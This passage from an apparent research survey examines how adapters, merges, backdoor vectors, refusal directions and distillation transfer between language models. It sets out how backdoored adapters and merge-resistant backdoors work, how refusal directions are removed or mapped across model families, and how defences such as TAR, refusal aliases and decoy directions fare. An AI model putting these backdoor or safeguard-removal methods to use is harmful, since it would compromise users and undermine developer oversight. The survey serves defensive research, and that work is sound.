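Adapters are easier to spread than whole models because they are small and people like to try them out. *LoRATK* counted 1,909 shared adapters for the Llama 2 7B base on Hugging Face in May 2025, 96% of them LoRA adapters. An infected adapter can still improve a model's performance on some task, which gives users a reason to download it.

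In the first version of that study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a backdoor moves with its adapter. They trained clean and backdoored versions of maths and coding adapters on the Llama 2 7B base. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when it answered questions about OpenAI, and the other made its answers about Joe Biden more negative. They then attached the adapters, unchanged, to Llama 2 Chat, so this was a transfer from parent to child.

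The retained effect R is the backdoor's effect on Chat divided by its effect on the base. Using the clean adapter as the baseline on each model leaves out whatever the maths or coding training did by itself. For the maths adapter's effect on sentiment, scored from 0 to 100 with higher numbers more positive, this gives

R = (53.84 − 75.00) / (31.79 − 76.21) = −21.16 / −44.42 ≈ 0.48

The other three follow in the same way.

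| Adapter and backdoor | Base, clean adapter | Base, infected | Chat, clean adapter | Chat, infected | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, inserted word | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Coding, inserted word | 0% | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0.18 |
| Maths, sentiment | 76.21 | 31.79 | 75.00 | 53.84 | 0.48 |
| Coding, sentiment | 73.08 | 29.74 | 72.51 | 58.71 | 0.32 |

All four backdoors carried over in part. The two in the maths adapter carried over more fully than the two in the coding adapter, and the adapters' ordinary skills showed the same pattern. The clean maths adapter raised maths accuracy by 2.55 percentage points on the base and 2.24 on Chat, a retained effect of 0.88. The clean coding adapter raised the coding score by 2.4 points on the base but lowered it by 1.4 on Chat.

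Two adapters are too few to establish that skills and backdoors transfer together. If they do, users would tend to keep the more dangerous adapters. Someone who tried the infected coding adapter on Chat would find the model worse at coding and would probably delete the adapter. The maths adapter with the inserted-word backdoor raised Chat's maths accuracy from 28.4% to 30.4%, but the model also mentioned Amazon in 60% of its answers about OpenAI.

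The insertion rates are also imprecise. Liu and colleagues report only multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 questions. With 40 questions, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way for a measured rate of 60%, and about 11 for a rate of 15%. The gap between the maths and coding adapters is too large to be sampling error in the questions, but retraining the adapters might have changed it.

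The comparison also doesn't include an infected adapter trained directly on Chat, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from moving the adapter. Because Meta trained Chat to be polite and harmless, even a backdoor made specifically for it might not reliably produce negative remarks about a politician.

The version of the study published in 2025, now called *LoRATK*, has much wider tests of a different kind. *LoRATK* combines infected adapters with useful ones made for the same model, using newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one of the paper's two recommended methods, averaged over several kinds of backdoor.

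| Useful adapter | Task score, useful adapter alone | Task score, combined | Backdoor success, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
| Coding | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |

An attacker could therefore reuse one infected adapter in many others, though the drop in coding performance is large enough for a user to notice. The base model stays the same in these tests, so they don't replace the Llama 2 figures as evidence of transfer between related models.

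Backdoored adapters exist for image models too. *When LoRA Betrays* reports 99.8% attack success for adapters that make a text-to-image model draw a chosen picture when a trigger word appears but otherwise leave it working normally. The many community models derived from Stable Diffusion would be a good place to test whether such backdoors transfer, since concept-erasing adapters already work on some of them.

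### Merging an infected model with clean ones

Averaging an infected model with clean ones dilutes the backdoor, sometimes enough to remove it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged an infected version of Llama 3 8B with two clean ones, each fine-tuned for a different text task. A standard backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs before the merge and on none afterwards, with all four merging methods they tried.

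A backdoor at a third of its strength can have little or no effect, rather than a third of its effect. As an invented example, suppose that the trigger produces the unwanted output with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −8 + 14s and s is the share of the backdoor that remains. At full strength, z is 6 and the output appears 99.8% of the time. At a third of the strength, z is about −3.3 and the output appears only 3% of the time. A success rate of 100% at full strength therefore doesn't show how much a backdoor can be diluted before it stops working.

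Yuan and colleagues then designed a backdoor to withstand merging. After merging, it succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On Llama with the simplest merging method, success stayed at 100% on all three tasks, including the two that the attacker was assumed not to know about. Without the trigger, the merged model's accuracy on these tasks was 74.4%, 84.6% and 84.8%, compared with 77.8%, 84.6% and 85.8% for a merge of clean models. Success was still 100% when six models were merged, and remained high when the infected model's share was only 20%. The attack also worked in merges with models published by other organisations, including a maths model from NVIDIA.

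These backdoors made the model output a fixed word, which is about as simple as a backdoor can be. A backdoor that makes an agent take a complicated action might be harder to preserve in a merge.

### Backdoors as vectors

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a backdoor as a task vector. They fine-tune one model on clean data and another on the same task with a backdoor, then subtract:

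b = θ_infected − θ_clean

The experiments use image classifiers based on CLIP, and the trigger is a patch covering 1% of the picture. Adding b to a clean model installs the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and scaling b up steeply raises the attack's success rate. Subtracting b weakens the backdoor.

Adding the vector from one attack can also strengthen another. This worked well when the attacks differed only in the patch's position or random seed, and less well when they had different target outputs or came from different image tasks.

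This overlap between attacks suggests a defence. Defenders rarely know which backdoor a downloaded model contains, but they can make a simple one themselves, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector from the merged model. If backdoor vectors resemble each other, subtracting this vector also removes part of the unknown backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues report that the defence works even when the defender knows nothing about the attack.

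The backdoor vectors of the two attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. That is high for vectors with so many entries, but subtracting the same vector from both can create similarity by itself. If a, b and c are unrelated (orthogonal) vectors of equal length, then a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, because both contain −c. Backdoor vectors computed with the same clean or infected model would share a component in this way, even if the backdoors were unrelated.

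A cosine in this range also leaves most of the unknown vector in place. Removing everything along a vector whose cosine with the unknown vector is c leaves √(1 − c²) of the unknown vector's length, which is 80% when c is 0.6. If the defence works well, either the shared part must matter far more to the backdoor than its size suggests, or a modest reduction must be enough to stop the backdoor working. The dilution results make the second explanation plausible, but neither has much support yet for language models, where the triggers are words and the outputs are whole texts.

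### Other ways to remove a merged backdoor

Yuan and colleagues tried three existing defences on their merged Llama model. The first rewords every input to try to remove the trigger. The second, CleanGen, compares the model's output with a reference model's during generation and replaces suspicious words. The third fine-tunes the merged model on a few hundred clean examples, then deletes some of its weights.

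| Defence | Backdoor success | Change in accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Rewording inputs | 38% to 45% | Down 0.4 to 1.8 points |
| CleanGen | 0% | Down 9 to 28 points |
| Fine-tuning and deleting weights | 100% | Down 2.8 to up 0.8 points |

CleanGen's perfect score depends on the backdoor producing an odd, fixed word. When the backdoor made the model give the wrong label for the task, which looks like an ordinary mistake, it still succeeded 70% to 72% of the time. Rewording lowers accuracy only slightly, but it requires a second model to rewrite every input, and the backdoor still works on about two inputs in five.

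Merging in a safety adapter does little to stop a backdoor. In *LoRATK*, it lowered backdoor success from 99.6% to 90.6% for an infected medical adapter and from 99.6% to 98.5% for a coding one. The safety adapter came from earlier work on toxic language and was not designed to stop backdoors. Liu and colleagues made a more specific one by training on normal answers to questions that contained the trigger. It reduced the share of answers containing the inserted word from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling its training data reduced the share further, though not to zero, and a defender would have to know the trigger already to train such an adapter.

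A language model's layers contain attention parts, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Liu and colleagues got better results by removing the feed-forward part of the infected maths adapter. The share of answers containing the inserted word fell from 92.5% to 35%, and sentiment returned most of the way to normal. Maths accuracy was at least as high as with the complete clean adapter. A user can try this without knowing the trigger, but it would ruin an adapter whose useful skill depends on its feed-forward part.

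### How the routes compare

A poisoned base model has the widest reach because every model built on it starts with the backdoor. But the attacker has to get the backdoor into a base that people use, and most people choose bases from a few well-known developers. An attacker could do this by publishing poisoned web text that one of these developers collects by accident. An attacker can also release an infected adapter or fine-tune without going through a trusted developer, but it affects only the people who download it.

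A backdoor's survival depends more on whether the attacker designed it to last than on how it reaches the related model. Standard backdoors lost much of their strength under repeated fine-tuning and disappeared completely in Yuan and colleagues' merges, while backdoors designed for those conditions lost almost none. Liu and colleagues hadn't adjusted their adapters to survive the move to Llama 2 Chat, so the retained effects of 0.18 to 0.65 may underestimate what an attacker could achieve by preparing for a particular sibling, or for several at once.

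### Why ordinary tests miss all three

A test without the trigger can't measure a backdoor, however the model acquired it, because infected models look like clean ones on ordinary inputs. Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. As finished agents, the poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test tasks without the trigger.

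Running more tests doesn't help much. If a trigger turns up by chance in one prompt per million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test includes the trigger, it may not activate the backdoor, as Hu and colleagues' rare string usually didn't. Testing every parent before a merge and testing the merged model both have this weakness. A backdoor is therefore harder to catch than the openly misaligned models discussed earlier, whose effect on a merge shows up in an ordinary safety test.

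Tools that look for triggers detect only the kinds of trigger their designers thought of. Wen and colleagues ran a filter that deletes unusual words from the input, and their length-triggered backdoor still worked at least 90.5% of the time. A scanner that searches for suspicious outputs did not flag the infected models either. Wen and colleagues note that a defender who suspected a length trigger could find it quite easily by giving the model similar texts of different lengths.

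Hu and colleagues recommend watching what a deployed agent does, because the attack has to end in a particular command, whatever the trigger. The operator can run the agent in a restricted environment, require a person to approve risky commands, or screen each command before it runs. These measures work the same way whether the backdoor came from a poisoned base, an infected adapter or a bad merge. They protect less against a model that only writes text, because the harm may be a brand name or an unfairly negative answer that is hard to tell from ordinary output.

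## Is a shared base necessary for transfer?

Nearly all the weight changes described so far were transferred between models that share a base. Copying a change between models of the same design that were pretrained separately usually fails because their hidden units are in different orders. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network feeds a number x to two hidden units and adds up their weighted outputs. In model A, the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones:

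y = 3 × max(0, x) + 1 × max(0, −x)

Model B has the same units in the opposite order:

y = 1 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, x)

The two models compute the same function. Suppose a developer fine-tunes A, and this changes only its first output weight, from 3 to 4.

| Model | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, unchanged | 6 | 2 |
| A, first output weight raised by 1 | 8 | 2 |
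| B, first output weight raised by 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B, second output weight raised by 1 | 8 | 2 |

In A, the change strengthens the response to positive inputs. Copying it to the same position in B strengthens the response to negative inputs, so it has to be moved to the second position to work. Averaging A and B works even worse, because the units' input weights of 1 and −1 cancel out and the averaged model outputs zero for every input. This is why separately trained networks usually lack linear mode connectivity.

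The same repair works in a larger network. A permutation matrix P reorders the units of layer ℓ, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order for the next layer:

W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ and W′_ℓ₊₁ = W_ℓ₊₁ Pᵀ

A weight change needs the same reordering as the weights it belongs to. But real models are harder to match than A and B because two pretraining runs don't learn exactly the same units, so even the best reordering translates the change only approximately.

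### Reordering the change

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tested this on two CLIP image models with the same design but different pretraining. They used a version of re-basin, a technique that reorders one model's units to bring it into another's basin. Their version uses only the two base models' weights and no data. It first pairs up the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and then the units inside each head. It compares heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units.

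They fine-tuned the first model on four tasks and added each weight change to the second model, once as it was and once reordered. The table shows the second model's accuracy.

| Task | No change added | Raw change | Reordered change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Textures | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| House numbers | 46.0% | 24.0% | 49.6% |

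The raw changes damaged the second model. Those for satellite photographs and house numbers also lowered its score on an unrelated image test by about 16 points, while no reordered change lowered it by more than half a point.

Reordering prevented the damage but kept little of the benefit. The fine-tuned first model scored well above 95% on every task except textures. Assuming direct fine-tuning would bring the second model to 95%, the reordered change retained about 11% of the possible gain on satellite photographs, 7% on house numbers and 2% on traffic signs.

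Results improved when Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled examples per class to tune how strongly the change acted in each layer. The reordered change gained 1 to 11 points, depending on the task. The raw change gained 8 points on satellite photographs and 5 on traffic signs, but still lost 16 on house numbers. A raw change may therefore contain something usable even for a separately pretrained model. Tuning a random change in the same way would show how much of that gain came from the tuning.

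### Matching directions instead of units

Other methods match the main directions of the two models' weight matrices. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, use a restricted adapter that can only strengthen or weaken directions already present in the base model's matrix W:

ΔW = U S Vᵀ

U and V hold the main output and input directions of W, and S is a diagonal matrix with 320 trainable numbers. To move the adapter, they project it onto the directions U_t and V_t of the target's matrix:

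ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW V_t V_tᵀ

This needs only the weights of both models. They skip layers where the two models' directions differ too much.

When the target's matrix is square, the full sets of directions in U_t and V_t span the whole space, so both projections leave ΔW unchanged and LoRA-X just copies the adapter. The copying worked because the models were closely related. The sources were two versions of Stable Diffusion, and the targets were either smaller models distilled from them or community versions.

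On a standard score for image quality, the transferred style adapters came within about 5% of adapters trained directly on the target. Their images were less varied in six of eight comparisons, by up to 13%. The restriction seems to have helped, because when Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved an ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter between two of the same models, it scored 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained directly. They did not report scores for the targets with no adapter, so it is unknown how much of the adapters' effect survived the transfer. They estimated that transfer between the two Stable Diffusion families would be harder, and did not attempt it.

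*Cross-LoRA* applies a similar projection to unrelated language models, also without data. When the matrices have different sizes, it first stretches or shrinks the directions to fit. The experiments used four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, on four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

Direct training had very little effect, so there was little for transfer to preserve. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and test, directly trained adapters raised accuracy by 1.3% of its starting value and transferred ones by 0.7%. In seven of the 16, the transferred adapter changed accuracy by 0.02% or less. Direct training helped most for Llama on a common-sense test, where it raised accuracy by 7.7% and the transferred adapter raised it by only 0.2%. On the harder science test, the transferred adapter did about as well as the directly trained one on Llama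 and better on Gemma. These results are too uneven to show that adapters can transfer reliably between model families.

### Matching activations

Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, match what the models compute instead of how their weights are arranged. They ran the same texts, about 65,000 tokens in all, through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a relative that also handles images. For each kind of layer input, they then used regression to find a matrix T that turns the second model's activations into an approximation of the first's:

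X_target T ≈ X_source

An adapter BA made for the first model becomes B(ATᵀ) on the second. Tᵀ translates the second model's activations before they reach A, so A's inputs are much closer to those it had in training.

GRAFT does not change B, so the adapter's output is still in the source model's coordinates. This is reasonable here because the language parts of the two models are so closely related. An unrelated target model would need a second translation on the output side.

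GRAFT also trains the translated adapter further on up to 3,000 examples of each new task. Over ten text tasks, its accuracy averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for new adapters trained for the same number of steps. The difference on individual tasks ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 4.6. The translation may account for only part of the gain, because the two sets of adapters differed in size and Dinh and colleagues did not compare GRAFT with the old adapter trained further without translation.

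The tests of these four methods covered image recognition, image style, multiple-choice questions and text classification, but not safety. We therefore don't know how well a safety adapter or a refusal-removing adapter would work after translation to an unrelated model. The evidence on refusals across model families comes from directions in the activations.

### Refusal directions in unrelated models

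*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether a refusal direction transfers between models with quite different architectures. Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Falcon-Mamba instead carries information forward in a running state. RWKV-6 also works without attention, and Zamba2 mixes the two approaches.

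The researchers ran the same prompts through a pair of models and found the rotation that best aligned their activations. They used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, then removed the mapped direction from each model. As a control, they mapped a random direction, made orthogonal to the target's own refusal direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers.

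| Target | Nothing removed | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, running-state part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing Llama's direction worked as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The RWKV-6 result is much weaker than it looks. Removing a random direction also broke many refusals, so not all of the rise can be credited to Llama's direction.

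The random control shows that the choice of direction matters, but it leaves another explanation open. Let h and b be a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so that h − b is its refusal direction. If a linear map M turns each source activation into roughly the target's activation for the same prompt, then

M(h − b)_source ≈ (h − b)_target

Any accurate map fitted on both kinds of prompt will therefore land near the target's own refusal direction, so success is weak evidence that the models share more than the ability to tell the two kinds apart. Bosco and Srinivasan raise a similar concern, so they used a rotation, which has less freedom to fit because it can turn a space but not stretch it. They also left whole categories of harm out of the fitting. On the hardest category, a harm detector carried over from a transformer had an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing,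 compared with 0.78 for the target's own detector. This is better evidence that the models organise harmful requests in similar ways.

The same technique can help a defender. When only a few labelled prompts were available for Falcon-Mamba, a detector carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, while a detector built from those labels alone caught 62.8%. Both wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

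Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports even larger effects. He describes one model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concepts and rebuilds it from the same concepts in another model. In eight pairs of models, six of them from different families, refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 0–14%. In one pair tested with controls, the rebuilt direction lowered the refusal rate by 81 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 2.

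Cristofano's results need independent confirmation. The paper describes one target, GPT-OSS-20B, as an anonymised internal model but also cites OpenAI's public documentation for it. It also states that the method uses no information about refusals from the target, but the 20 concepts include the contrasts between harmful and harmless requests and between refusing and complying, so the target supplies much of that information.

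In both studies, the researchers had to translate the direction before using it. Bosco and Srinivasan cite earlier work in which directions copied between models without translation did not transfer. A shared base can make translation unnecessary, as it did for Tülu's direction on Meta's Instruct version. But a shared base isn't always enough, since the Llama base model's direction barely affected Instruct.

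### Passing safety on through training

Distillation also avoids the problem of mismatched weights, by training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student is trained only on text and probabilities from the teacher, so the order of the units in each model doesn't matter.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used distillation to transfer a kind of safety that is expensive to create. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining, from web text that its developers had rewritten to be safer. Its refusals survive later fine-tuning unusually well, but its general ability is poor. The students were SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same design as the teacher but was pretrained in the ordinary way, and two larger Llama models.

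Each student wrote its own continuations of prompts from the safety data. At every position, training moved the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The Llama models divide text into different tokens, so the method first matched up stretches of text for them. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on school maths and measured average attack success on four sets of harmful requests.

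| Model | Ordinary safety training, before → after maths | With distillation, before → after maths |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

Attack success after fine-tuning was 64% lower with distillation in SmolLM2, 38% lower in the smaller Llama and 29% lower in the larger one. Resemblance to the teacher may explain the difference, but the Llama students were also bigger and needed the extra token-matching step. With a cruder matching method, attack success in Llama-3.2-3B reached 23.6%, higher than with ordinary safety training.

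SmolLM2 lost little general ability, averaging about 48% on four tests with either method, compared with 27% for the teacher. Two control experiments with SmolLM2 suggest that both the teacher and the training method were necessary. With a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining, attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time after the maths training. The rate was 15.5% when the student imitated text written by SafeLM instead of having its own text corrected.

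The students didn't inherit all of the teacher's robustness. The success rate of attacks on SafeLM itself rose only to 0.8% after the maths training. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the maths data with harmful examples, distillation no longer had any advantage over ordinary safety training. SafeLM was the only safety teacher in these experiments, so the results may not hold for other teachers.

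### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In their best-known experiment, a teacher that favoured a particular animal produced data, such as lists of numbers, with no explicit references to the animal. A student trained on the data came to favour the same animal.

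Their explanation relies on shared starting weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the student start at θ and let the teacher be θ + τ, where τ is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jτ. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size η, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

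τ · (ηJᵀJτ) = η‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the data is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, τ, and usually moves it closer. The student can pick up the trait along with the rest of τ, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the overlap between its step and τ can be negative.

This argument shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for the student to move towards the teacher, but not that they are necessary. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, however, which made shared weights seem necessary.

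Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that transfer does not require a shared base. They used families of small language models whose developers had varied one part of pretraining at a time. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number lists, and measured the probability that the student would name that animal. Control students learned from the number lists of teachers without that preference.

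In the table, a run succeeds if the student's probability is higher than every control's. The last column gives the median rise, in percentage points, among successful runs only.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
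| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row. For Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 runs succeeded, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than 586 successes.

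Sharing a pretrained model, which is what this report means by sharing a base, still mattered most by far. Sharing the random weights from before pretraining made a clear difference in Pythia but none in OLMo, where sharing the training text seems to have helped slightly more. The medians also overstate the effects between unrelated models, because they exclude the failed runs, which were the majority.

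Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that kept only these frequencies. In Pythia, the lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect when teacher and student were the same model. In OLMo, they produced 5% to 36%. Any student can learn these frequencies from the text, whatever its weights. It is less clear why learning them would make a model favour bears or elephants.

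The preference also passed between unrelated models when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities, much as in Shang and colleagues' method. A developer who uses distillation to pass on safety could therefore accidentally pass on other traits of the teacher. Tang and colleagues tested only harmless preferences and only models with about a billion weights or fewer.

### What a shared base makes possible, and what it makes cheap

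Transfer seems to require a shared base only when the weight change is copied unaltered. Copying unaltered changes between CLIP models with different pretraining made the receiving models worse, whereas many models that share a base benefit from each other's changes without adjustment. A shared base lets someone publish one file that users can apply, without data or training, to models the publisher has never seen.

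For everything else, a shared base makes transfer easier but isn't required. Without one, a developer can still transfer a refusal direction by running a set of prompts through both models, or distill safety into each student separately. A shared base helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker who can run harmful and harmless prompts through an open model can compute its refusal direction directly, and so has little need for one from another model. A defender with several models that share a base can train one safety adapter and try it on all of them, while distillation takes a new training run for every student.

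## Can a base model be built so that its safeguards survive in its descendants?

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anybody can change them. Call the protected model's weights θ_G. A safeguard built into them could face three kinds of change:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** gives θ_G + T. Here T teaches a harmless task, and any damage to safety is an accident.
- **Deliberate removal** gives θ_G + H. Somebody works out H from the protected weights in order to break the safeguard.
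- **An imported change** gives θ_G + Δ. Somebody made Δ on an unprotected relative and copied it over.

A safeguard that no deliberate attack could remove would also survive training on harmless data and changes from an imported file, since an attacker could use either method. No known safeguard is that strong. Researchers can only measure how well a safeguard resists particular attacks, and resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to others.

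A safeguard may survive ordinary fine-tuning only because T rarely points in the direction that reduces safety fastest, whereas an attacker chooses H to do so. A safeguard that survives a short simulated attack may still wear off during much longer training on harmless data. Imported changes raise a separate problem because their makers worked on a model without the safeguard, such as the protected model's parent, so a defence that misleads people who examine the protected model would not have misled them.

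### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, prepares a model for deliberate removal by attacking it during training. The researchers start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that suppresses knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They repeatedly fine-tune a copy to undo the safeguard, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same kind of attack achieves less. The training minimises

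λ₁ × (average of L_safe(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

L_safe is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. L_keep is high when the unattacked original gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its activations on that text drift from their starting values. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

The choice of L_safe mattered greatly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, the model learned to raise it sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text eventually hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

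Calculating exactly how adjusting the original model's weights θ would alter a whole fine-tuning run is impractical, so TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed change δ to θ. Each training step then adjusts θ to make θ + δ safer. A weight change imported from another model has the same form, but TAR always computes δ from the protected model itself, so a change made on an unprotected relative could be quite different from any that TAR trained against.

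The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The figures after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Field | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
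| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a general-purpose model. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also resisted attackers unevenly when they trained adapters, the easiest kind of change to share.

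Later evaluations were less favourable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes TAR as brittle under simple variations of fine-tuning attacks. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the best resistance confirmed by outside testers lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences are hard to compare because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), studies differ in their attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker.

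### Hiding the refusal signal

Some attackers edit the weights to remove the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning. Three defences from 2026 try to keep attackers from estimating that direction accurately.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a substitute. In the simplest version, r is the refusal direction, with length 1, and a is a small random vector, the alias. Each matrix W that writes the signal becomes

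W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

*W′* writes the direction *a* where *W* would have written *r*, and leaves output at right angles to *r* unchanged. Truong then edits the later matrices that read these activations so that they respond to *a* roughly as they did to *r*.

In the table, a higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse, and the arrows show the effect of an attack that removes the refusal direction.

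| Model | Refusal score, no defence | Refusal score, aliases | School maths, no defence | School maths, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 7.8 | 70% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 → −16.0 | 7.2 → −1.3 | 56% | 34% |

The aliases prevented about 45% of the fall in Llama and 63% in Gemma, but Gemma lost a large part of its maths ability. Truong tested only one kind of attack. He warns that the method is pointless if an attacker has the original weights, since the attacker can remove refusals from those instead. A developer would therefore need to apply it before a model's first release, which is no longer possible for Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

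Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retested the aliases on Qwen2.5-7B with five attacks. Average harm scores stayed between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 54% of the model's answers were coherent and 53% addressed the question. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from damage to the model. However, the results varied widely between runs, and the retest used default settings, whereas Truong had tuned the method for each model.

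*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger false one. On harmful requests, a few edited units write this decoy at right angles to the refusal direction. If the decoy is s times as strong as the real signal, the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction has a cosine of 1/√(1 + s²) with the real one, or about 0.10 when s is 10. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction lowered attack success only from 85% to 72%, while decoys optimised against a simulated attack lowered it to 2%.

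The defence was weaker against more persistent attackers. An automated tool that tried 200 different edits reached 18%, compared with 89% on the undefended model. An attacker who re-estimated the direction after each removal reached 65%, compared with 58% against the best competing defence. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original model and does no fine-tuning. An attacker with a copy could estimate the direction from the original model, which has no decoy.

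Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, shrinks the difference that the attacker measures. It projects the activations onto the estimated refusal direction and calculates

separability = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the means are 6 apart and both variances are 1, separability is 18. If the means are 1 apart, it is 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap. INSEP trains an adapter to lower this number while the model keeps refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. (Varied refusal wording, by contrast, spreads the signal over more directions.)

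On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. The automated tool gave 0.85 without a defence and 0.17 with INSEP. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, INSEP averaged 0.80 on a score that combines safety, answer quality and general knowledge. The next best defence averaged 0.56, and no defence averaged 0.47. But the prompts used in the attacks largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues also did not test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

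### The parent's refusal direction

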